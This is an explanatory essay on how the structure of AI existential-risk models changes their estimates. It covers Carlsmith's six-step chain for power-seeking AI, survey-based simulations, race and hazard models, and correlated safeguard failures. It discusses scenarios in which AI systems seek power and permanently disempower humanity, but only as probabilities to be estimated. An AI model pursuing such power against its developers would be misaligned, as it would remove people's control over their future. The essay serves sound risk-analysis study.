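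Soares tried a similar check on himself. His three-step total was 77%. When he filled in all six steps off the cuff, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had predicted the drop and attributed it to the fallacy. His numbers are slightly inconsistent, because if strong incentives are certain, adding them as a step shouldn't lower the alignment step from 95% to 90%.

Soares's answer differed by eight percentage points between the two formats, but he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart in both. The number of steps therefore explains little of their disagreement, unless the habit of giving middling probabilities had already shaped Carlsmith's beliefs before he wrote the short version.

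Carlsmith's main reply was that short arguments can mislead too, because they can hide necessary steps. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A single guess at the whole event would probably be too high, and splitting it up shows how much has to happen. He thinks the person building an argument has to work out how many separate conditions it has, and that any underlying fact that would make several steps likely should be its own step. For AI, his candidates for such facts included very rapid progress and a general inability of governments and companies to cope.

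He also gave an explanation other than bias for his low total. He was somewhat more hopeful than Soares about many separate things, including how hard alignment is, how suddenly AI will improve and how competently people will respond, and these differences added up. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if these doubts are independent, but the product is too low if they all come from a general sense that things usually turn out all right.

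### When safety is the chain

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two ways of modelling the risk. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning a catastrophe happens only if all of its conditions hold. In a disjunctive model, such as one that Soares set out in 2022, any one of several conditions is enough to cause a catastrophe, so avoiding it requires that none of them hold.

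The estimate can change a lot depending on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the risk is 26%. If safety instead requires six things to go right, with the same 80% chances, the chance of safety is 26% and the risk is 74%.

Nobody can consistently accept both chains, because the chances of catastrophe and safety must add up to 100% and these add up to 52%. A person can keep the 26% risk and raise the six safety requirements to about 95% each, so that they multiply to 74%, or keep the 80% figures for safety and raise the steps towards catastrophe to about 95% each. The remaining possibility is that some items on one of the lists aren't necessary.

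The choice between the two models depends largely on what happens when some things go well and others badly. Suppose six factors, such as how hard alignment is and how careful developers are, each have an independent 50% chance of turning out well. All six turn out badly in 1.6% of cases, all six turn out well in another 1.6%, and the remaining 97% are mixed. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 1.6% if it requires all six to turn out badly, and 98.4% if avoiding it requires all six to turn out well.

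Soares illustrated the reversal with three requirements for humanity to survive to 2070. We would need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is good at it (60%). These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers weren't his own. He wanted to show that someone trying to be reasonably uncertain could arrive at a high risk as easily as a low one.

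Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. For example, a less competent research community could still solve an easy version of the problem, and some people would survive short timelines. If worlds that lack at least one requirement still had a 50% chance of survival, the overall chance of survival would be 61%. To reach Carlsmith's own figure of about 95%, those worlds would need a survival rate of about 94%. Changing the number of steps in the argument can't establish what that rate actually is.

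Lifland made a similar reversal by arguing that safety depends on reaching a state where nobody deploys a system that can take over. He compared the problem to a board game in which good players work towards a position from which they expect to win. He thought Carlsmith's framing encouraged readers to ask only whether one particular system would cause a disaster.

The number of developers can matter a great deal. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of holding back and decide independently, the chance that all ten do is only 60%. But the multiple stage fallacy applies here too. Developers watch the same accidents and may face the same laws, so if nine have held back, the tenth probably will as well. Multiplying the ten figures as if the decisions were independent would overstate the danger.

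Carlsmith accepted that the report could have said more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. He thought a forecast of good outcomes in general would be too broad for the report, because it would have to cover misuse of obedient AI and threats unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that you could consider only obvious catastrophes and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

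### Experiments on splitting

Psychologists studied how dividing an event into parts affects people's estimates long before this argument about AI. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested diagrams that sort the reasons a car won't start into four to eight branches.

In one comparison, experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that was missing three of those branches.

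The missing causes still stop cars from starting, so the second group should have put all of those cases under "all other problems". If the first group had put 30 cars under the three branches and 10 under "all other problems", the second group should have put 40 there. The mechanics put only some of the missing cases under that heading, and so did students. Participants also judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

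Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested whether this happens because people forget causes they can't see, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree to be complete. They concluded that forgetting was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that confusion over the branches could add to it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still failed to adjust fully. Expertise may offer less protection to people forecasting an AI takeover, because nobody has seen one, whereas mechanics have seen many broken cars.

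In Carlsmith's estimate, these results bear most directly on the one or two percentage points he adds for takeovers that don't fit his steps. That addition plays the same role as "all other problems" in the car tree. The experiments suggest that people tend to make such a category too small, but they don't show how much bigger his should be.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general account, in which people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Describing an event by its parts, which they call unpacking, makes it seem more likely. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

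The second effect could matter for a chain like Carlsmith's. Each of its six steps is a point where catastrophe could be avoided, so a reader who works through them has in effect seen the alternative to catastrophe unpacked into six parts. Support theory therefore predicts a lower estimate than the same reader would give if asked a single question. By the same reasoning, listing different routes to catastrophe should raise the estimate.

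Carlsmith words each of his six steps positively. Asking readers for the probability that each step is false probably wouldn't show whether using six steps lowered the overall probability. In their work on support theory, Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to about 100%, so a reader who gives a step 40% will probably give its negation about 60%.

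Evidence is mixed on whether unpacking an event into named examples raises its judged probability, as support theory predicts. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared packed and unpacked descriptions of the same events, varying how typical the examples were, and found no evidence of this effect. The result of unpacking may therefore depend on which examples a question mentions.

These experiments also differ from Carlsmith's chain in how the probabilities combine. People in the car experiment divided cases among alternative causes, whose probabilities add, while Carlsmith's reviewers gave conditional probabilities for successive steps, which multiply. The experiments make it plausible that the form of a question changes the answer, but they don't measure how much lower an estimate of AI catastrophe would be with six steps than with three. A difference between two forms also doesn't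 show which answer is closer to the truth, because a longer list may make someone give too much weight to its items or may remind them of something they had forgotten.

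## What happens when each step is given a range instead of a single number?

Carlsmith's reviewers gave one number for each step, but few people are that sure of their numbers. Someone who puts a step at 40% might also accept 10% or 70%. It seems natural to put such ranges into the model and carry the uncertainty through to the total. An analysis from 2022 did this with a survey's answers, and the estimate fell from about 19% to 1.6%, although nobody had offered a new reason to think AI safe. The estimate fell because of the kinds of average the analysis used, so the drop is weak evidence that the risk is low.

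### A method from the search for aliens

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that we might expect it to contain other civilisations, yet we see none. This expectation often rests on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to get N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. The factors include how often life begins on suitable planets and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most users of the equation put in a single best guess for each factor.

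A toy example shows how single guesses can hide uncertainty. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has no intelligent life 21% of the time. The average number of inhabited stars is still 100, but a few draws with very many inhabited stars raise that average, and the median is only about 9.

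For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues collected the published estimates of each of the seven factors. They repeatedly drew one estimate per factor at random and multiplied them together. Each result is a total that a researcher could have published by combining other people's numbers. These estimates of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below 1. Someone who takes this literature seriously should therefore think there is about a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy. When Sandberg and colleagues used their own ranges for the factors, that chance rose to 52%.

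Lumina, the company behind the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model and got a 48% chance that we are alone. It could not reproduce all the published figures, and it thought the range for how often life begins was implausibly wide. With much milder assumptions about that factor, the chance was still 10–23%, so the broad conclusion held.

### Forty-two respondents and 5,000 synthetic estimates

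Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied the same method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if people build AGI. The Future Fund would have counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change.

The contest asked about the risk once AGI exists and set no deadline for the catastrophe, so Carlsmith's numbers didn't fit. Bates surveyed readers of three online AI-risk forums and got 42 responses, 14 from people who called themselves at least marginal experts. The survey dropped Carlsmith's feasibility step and added one to exclude cases where people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

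| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
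| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts were more worried, and Bates attributed nearly all of the difference to the disempowerment step. But on a log scale, that step accounts for about three-fifths of the gap between the two products, and the step on deliberate misuse accounts for about a fifth. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed a great deal about whether people could contain a misbehaving system.

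Bates then produced 5,000 synthetic estimates, each by drawing one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.65%, and the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability, was 1.6%.

The results are lopsided because a high draw cannot offset a low one when the steps are multiplied. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, so many of the synthetic estimates included an answer that low.

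### From 18.7% to 1.6%

The next table shows how much the result depends on what Bates averaged and how. Some respondents skipped questions, so the figures don't match exactly.

| What goes into the average | Type of average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers about the overall risk | Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Answers to each step, with the six averages then multiplied | Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% |
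| Answers to each step, with the six averages then multiplied | Arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| The 5,000 synthetic totals | Arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| The 5,000 synthetic totals | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | Arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

Even the single-number estimate of 18.7% depends on how the survey's answers are averaged. It uses the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If nine people give a step 99% and one gives it 50%, the arithmetic mean is 94.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 98.4%. Answers to most of the survey's steps were high, so this method raised their averages, and the increases compounded over six steps. With arithmetic means, the product is 9.7%.

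Replacing those six averages with 5,000 random draws changes almost nothing. The arithmetic mean moves from 9.7% to 9.65%, and Bates put the difference down to the missing answers. This has to happen when the draws are independent. For any two uncertain numbers x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the arithmetic mean and cov, the covariance, measures whether the two tend to be high together. Independent draws have zero covariance, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the ranges are.

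The rest of the fall, from 9.65% to 1.6%, comes from going back to the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to extreme answers. This average raised the estimates for the individual steps, but it lowers the total because most of the synthetic totals are low and the extra weight goes to ones such as one in ten thousand.

Averaged by the geometric mean of odds, the respondents' direct answers gave a risk of 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% given by the products of their own answers to the six steps. Splitting the question may have biased their step answers downwards, as Yudkowsky would predict, or they may not have worked out what their steps implied. A few very low products also pull the second average down sharply, and the arithmetic mean of the products is 17.3%.

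### Which average should someone bet on?

One commenter on the essay tested the geometric mean with a game. You toss a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. You win if both land heads. Your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%.

Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. With a 25% chance of winning, the bet gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking. Someone who believed the chance was 9% would expect to lose about $11 and refuse. Refusing would be a mistake, because over many rounds, with a new second coin chosen each time, players would win about a quarter of the time.

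Bates replied that neither average was clearly right for this use, but still weakly preferred the geometric mean. A simple mean treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly the same, although their odds differ a hundredfold. Bates's main point was that the distribution matters more than any average of it. An average may not match any actual case, just as no individual has the average number of legs, which is slightly below two.

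The commenter thought the geometric mean of odds was reasonable for pooling several experts' forecasts of the same thing, but that a person who has turned those forecasts into their own uncertain beliefs should act on the arithmetic mean. Jaime Sevilla, who usually argues for the geometric mean of odds, similarly recommends it for combining forecasters' all-things-considered views, but recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true.

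By that test the arithmetic mean suits Bates's reading of the results. Bates treats the synthetic estimates as worlds we might be in and concludes that we probably live in a low-risk one. Even if half of those worlds have almost no risk, the chance of catastrophe is the average over all of them, which is 9.65% in the simulation. That is inside the contest's 7–35% range, while 1.6% is far below it. Pooling the synthetic estimates as opinions is harder to justify, because each one combines answers from different people and nobody holds it.

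Ranges do change the answer to the Fermi question, because the chance of an empty galaxy depends on more than the average number of civilisations. If the expected number is N, the chance that the galaxy has none is about e⁻ᴺ, which falls steeply as N rises. Suppose N is either 0 or 200, with even odds. The average is 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 50%, whereas it would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴ if N were certain to be 100. By contrast, if the risk of AI catastrophe is either 0% or 20%, with even odds, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the same as if the risk were certain to be 10%.

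### What is a low-risk world?

Bates defended the idea of low-risk worlds with a story about a house. An estate agent tells the owner that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and all the others 1%, so 10% is an average that applies to no actual house. The owner should now find out who did the wiring, because a house wired by the bad electrician should be sold or rewired, while any other house needs very little done.

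The story depends on a fact about the wiring that the owner can discover, and the survey may not contain anything like it. Another commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. One thinks the outcome will depend on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Only the second believes in high-risk and low-risk worlds, but both would give the same answers to the survey.

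The spread of the synthetic estimates therefore measures how much 42 people disagree, which can be much more or much less than the uncertainty any of them feels. Ten people who all gave 50% for the second respondent's reasons would produce no spread, though each would believe that the world is either very safe or very dangerous. Bates accepts part of this, and says the result shows what people interested in AI risk believe and is only as reliable as they are. Even so, the claim that "about half of worlds are below 3%" describes mixtures of their answers.

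### How firm is the result?

Bates ran several checks on the lopsided pattern.

- Using only the 14 self-described experts, about 35–40% of synthetic estimates were below 3%, compared with about half for everyone. The geometric mean was the highest of the three main analyses.
- The "modified Carlsmith" check used the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, with feasibility set to 100% and the implied odds multiplied by 1.5 so that the overall risk matched the Future Fund's. Again, about 35–40% of estimates were below 3%. Bates said that the multiplier had no methodological justification.
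- In a check with almost no uncertainty, Bates moved each of Carlsmith's numbers by at most 1%, twenty times over, and drew from those. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's own total.
- Merging steps to leave four instead of six made very low totals rarer, but left the geometric mean about the same.

These checks show that the pattern comes from wide disagreement about the steps, not from the software. They don't show which average to use, because a product of widely spread independent numbers will be lopsided whether the true risk is 1% or 10%.

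At a commenter's suggestion, Bates also removed the highest and lowest 10% of the answers to each step, about four at each end. This raised the headline geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. After the trimming, only the disempowerment step still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. The 1.6% therefore depends heavily on a few very low answers, which may come from careful sceptics or from people who filled in the form quickly.

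### Steps that move together

So far the draws have been independent, but one underlying belief, such as how capable AI will be, can raise or lower the probabilities of several steps together. The table below uses two steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| How the two steps vary | Possible totals | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 50% for certain | 25% | 25% | 25% |
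| Independently | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Always high together or low together | 1%, 81% | 41% | 17% |
| One always high when the other is low | 9%, 9% | 9% | 9% |

If the chances of the two steps rise and fall together, the range raises the probability to bet on from 25% to 41%. As with the trick coins, seeing the first step happen raises the chance of the second, here to 82%, and 0.50 × 0.82 = 0.41. The risk can also fall if the chances move in opposite directions. Bates suggests that if the easiest route to AGI were to copy human brains into computers, the systems might be easy to align because they would start with human values.

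Random draws discard these links. One commenter imagined a respondent who gives 10% to each of six steps and another who gives 99% to each. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Drawing each step's answer from one or the other at random usually takes two to four answers from each person, and the mean of the resulting totals is 2.6%. The better summary is 47% if one of the two is right about AI in general, and 2.6% if each is right about some of the steps. If the first step happens, we should put more trust in the other answers of the respondent who gave 99%, but the random draws don't make this adjustment.

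The survey respondents were less extreme, but mixing their answers also lowered the average, from 17.3% for their own totals to 9.65%. Missing answers may explain some of this drop, but much of it must come from people who were consistently optimistic or pessimistic. The geometric mean fell less, from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated but thought the results would still hold. The answers were more correlated than chance would explain, mostly around the alignment step. Bates judged that an error of about 50% didn't matter much when the uncertainty covered a factor of ten or more, though it does matter to someone deciding whether to report 10% or 17%. Another commenter objected that the correlations should be calculated using logarithms, because the steps are multiplied together, and that a few consistent optimists had too much influence.

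### An interactive version

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a model that lets readers make these changes themselves. The model is part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project and runs in a web browser on Analytica. Users move six sliders, one for each of Carlsmith's premises, and the model shows the probability of reaching each stage. They can also load any reviewer's numbers or weight the reviewers differently. Another option is to mix in a separate estimate that ignores the six steps and starts from broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true.

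The model bases the range for each step on how much the reviewers disagreed. It converts their answers into log-odds, measures how widely they vary, and centers a bell curve with that spread on a chosen value, such as the reviewers' median or the user's own number. The curve for the feasibility step is almost flat because the reviewers disagreed so much about it, while the curve for the last step sits close to 100%.

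Using the reviewers' medians and spread, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1% and about a 10% chance that one would put it above 15%. The reviewers' actual totals were higher: of the ten named reviewers whose numbers appear in the earlier table, three were below 1% and three were at 30% or more. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but the mismatch is likely because the model draws each step independently, while several reviewers were pessimistic or optimistic at nearly every step.

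The most useful display starts with Carlsmith's estimates and widens the range around all six steps at once. With no range, the total is his 5%. As the ranges widen, the median total falls to about 0.75%, while the arithmetic mean falls only slightly. The mean falls because the model holds each step's median fixed as it widens the range. If each step's mean is held fixed instead, the overall mean doesn't fall.

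Wider ranges can lower the median risk when the steps lead to catastrophe and raise it when they lead to safety, even if the mean risk stays the same. In the first case, someone who looked only at the median might conclude that the less we know about AI, the safer we are. For the second case, suppose survival requires two independent things, each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%. The mean risk is 75%, the same as if each requirement had a 50% chance.

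## What happens when the model itself is built differently?

Most of the changes so far have been to the probabilities in Carlsmith's model, the ranges around them or the number of steps. The model has kept its basic form, a list of conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. A modeller also has to decide which routes to disaster to include, whether to represent the order of events, which outcomes end the process and which uncertainties to treat as independent. These choices can change an estimate even if the judgements about each step stay the same.

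### A race to come first

Carlsmith's chain estimates the probability that AI systems will get past every obstacle to taking power by 2070. It leaves out events that could prevent a takeover by happening first, such as researchers finding a reliable way to control AI or a nuclear war destroying civilisation.

In a second essay, Bates uses the survey of 42 forum readers and turns the chain into a "Race to End Humanity" with three runners.

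- Out-of-control AI has to clear the steps of a chain like Carlsmith's. Each step has a probability, and getting from one to the next takes time. The model assumes that people will build the AI in question before 2070.
- Alignment finishes when researchers find a solution so good that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero.
- Unrelated catastrophe covers other ways for humanity to lose its future. A totalitarian regime could take over at any time from now. A deadly pandemic or an asteroid counts only after the invention of AI, because an earlier one would have prevented it. Bates also puts the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe here.

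A computer simulates the race thousands of times, each time drawing dates at random from the respondents' answers and recording which runner finishes first. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its average so that only the timing could change the result.

The survey's answers give a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI in an ordinary chain, almost the same as the 9.7% from multiplying their arithmetic means. The race model gives 6.7%, about a third less.

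The risk falls because the dates are uncertain. The respondents' median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. If those dates were certain, alignment would come a few years too late. For example, if a catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2040, 2060 or 2080, the medians are still 2055 and 2060, but alignment comes first in four of the nine combinations.

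Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% comes from runs in which a nuclear war or a totalitarian government causes a catastrophe before AI can. Bates says that quite a lot of the probability moved to outcomes like these.

### What the race depends on

Bates ran the race model with AI arriving in 2024 and then in 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points for each year of delay, though Bates wasn't confident that the model was good enough for such a judgement. The race model also makes less difference for people who expect a catastrophe soon, because there is then little time to solve alignment first. Their estimates should be closer to those of the ordinary chain model.

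The estimate also depends on how missing answers are treated. About 20% of the responses put alignment strictly before catastrophe. Among respondents who thought alignment was possible within a century, 65% expected it to come first, so most respondents must have given no date for alignment within the century. Bates took a blank to mean that the respondent thought alignment was impossible, and some respondents' comments supported this. If some of them didn't know, alignment should come first more often and the risk should be lower than 6.7%.

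Another problem could instead make the risk estimate too low, because the race may count alignment research twice. The chain already contains a step for how hard alignment is. Bates reads that step as the chance that alignment is so easy that it needs no work, and uses the race for cases where it is hard but possible. Respondents may not have made this distinction. Carlsmith's own 40% for the step already allowed for decades of research, and if respondents' estimates did too, the race counts that research a second time.

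Bates also treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk from out-of-control AI, and admits that this is probably unrealistic. An exploratory version added a test that could show whether a system was aligned before anyone gave it power, and the estimated risk fell further. Bates guessed that a convincing model of alignment in several stages might halve it again. But if a method that controls today's systems stops working on more capable ones, a model that treats alignment as permanent will underestimate the risk.

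A lack of time may not be the main obstacle to alignment either. If money or expertise matters more, a delay helps only if it brings more of them. The race model also leaves out how governments might change their funding as the danger becomes clearer. Bates thought Carlsmith's chain was better in this respect because it makes no specific predictions about timing that could turn out wrong.

### Danger per month and danger per step

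In Bates's model, a delay helps because it leaves more time to solve alignment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which a delay can also do harm. The model covers an 18-month takeoff, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe in this model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

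The model works with a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of

P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%.

Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world and builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slower development therefore adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard, unless people use the extra time for safety research, which lowers both.

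*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same kind of model and gives a 75% probability of catastrophe if nobody slows development. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, split equally between state and step hazard at about 0.69 each. If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything from the delay, the state hazard would double and the probability would rise to 87.5%. If people also used the extra time to halve both hazards, it would fall to about 65%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on this model, likewise concludes that delay lowers the risk only if the gain from safety research outweighs the extra exposure.

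Gan's main alternative is for a lab to do safety research first and develop more capable models afterwards. Gan's model assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months. A lab that starts development a year later can therefore follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's scenario this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario's main case assumes.

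Gan took the 75% as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so the 8% also depends on a guess. Still, the comparison shows how much an estimate can depend on what developers do. Someone who accepted both figures and thought the two policies equally likely would report a risk of about 42%, which doesn't match the risk under either policy.

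### Which outcomes end the process?

In Bates's race, the first runner to finish ends the process. In reality people might recover from a disaster, or lose control permanently without one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential risk to allow for both possibilities. They count three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. If C is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, E is any of the three endpoints, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three after such a disaster, then

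P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% and the chance of avoiding a permanent loss afterwards is 60%. The chance of permanent loss through a disaster is then 4%. If there is also a 3% chance that people gradually hand over so much authority to AI that they can never get it back, the total is 7%. A model that includes only disasters gives the second route a probability of zero, so its estimate is 4%.

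The chance of recovery can be misleading by itself. In this example, the 10% risk of disaster consists of a 6% risk of one that people would recover from and a 4% risk of one that leads to permanent loss. Suppose new safeguards reduce the first risk to 1% and the second to 3%. The chance of recovering from a disaster falls from 60% to 25%, because most of the remaining risk is of permanent loss, but the existential risk from disasters has also fallen, from 4% to 3%.

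Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities of their own. They object to multiplying general factors such as capability, autonomy and access to the outside world into a single score, because one factor at zero would make the whole score zero, even though a person can do great harm with an AI system that has very little autonomy.

### Routes left out

In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

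Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Grey and Segerie also cover misuse, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. They include gradual changes that might do permanent damage as well, including concentration of power, the lock-in of one set of values and growing dependence on AI.

Bates's survey gives some idea of how much an extra route to catastrophe can add to an estimate. With an ordinary chain, the estimated risk of AI catastrophe is about 18% if it includes people deliberately using AI to cause one, and about 10% if it doesn't. Adding misuse raises the estimate by more than the race lowers it.

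When several routes to catastrophe are possible, the total risk is at least the risk from the most likely route and at most the sum of the risks from all of them. Suppose the risks are 5% from power-seeking AI, 4% from misuse and 3% from gradual disempowerment. The total is then between 5% and 12%, and it's 11.5% if the routes are independent. An estimate for one route is therefore a lower bound on the total, provided that estimate is right. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% for power-seeking AI is ten times too high would get a total of at most 7.5% with the other two routes included.

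Risk modellers face the same problem when they estimate smaller harms. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such estimates can help compare ways of reducing a risk, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Nobody has an objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

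### Safeguards that fail together

Independence assumptions can matter even more than missing routes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, where any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

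A small shared weakness is enough to undo most of the benefit of having several safeguards. If each of ten safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, but one percentage point of that comes from a cause that defeats all ten at once, the chance of total failure is about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, such as developers refusing to make sacrifices for safety or AI capabilities advancing very suddenly. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though some share fewer than others. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated.

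It's hard to add these correlations to a model because there are so many of them. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have ten pairs that could be correlated, while ten inputs have 45. Carlsmith's six steps have 15. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But estimating every correlation can add so much uncertainty that the more realistic model is no more useful than the simple one.

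### Models of smaller harms

The most detailed recent models estimate damage from cyberattacks rather than the probability of existential catastrophe. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. For each type, they calculated the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

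They then tested how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty in the total by comparing the full range of possible totals with the range that would remain if that factor were known. All four contributed to a similar degree, so better information about just one would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

The results also depended on who supplied the numbers. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would increase the risk, and had language models answer as if they were experts. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times what the models estimated. They disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and less about probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

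The best AI systems of the time appeared to reduce the expected damage in two of the nine scenarios. One reason was that the language models produced narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the earlier ones for attacks without AI, which included a small chance of very large losses. Leaving out that chance lowered the average and made AI look less dangerous. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

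A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, presents the general method. They intend it for loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but don't claim that it suits risks that spread slowly through society, such as labour market disruption. Gradual disempowerment is probably that kind of risk, so the method could miss it even if successfully extended to loss of control.

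The table shows which of these works estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

| Work | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bates's race | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming people build it by 2070 | 6.7% |
| Gan | Irreversible loss of control during a takeoff period | 75% at full speed (an input), 8% with safety research first |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment | No probability |
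| Murray and colleagues | Yearly economic damage from nine types of cyberattack | Dollars, with no probability of catastrophe |
| Jackson and colleagues | Methods for modelling severe misuse and some kinds of loss of control | No estimate |

### Allowing for a wrong model

A model's answer is the probability of an event on the assumption that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a correction for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

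P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

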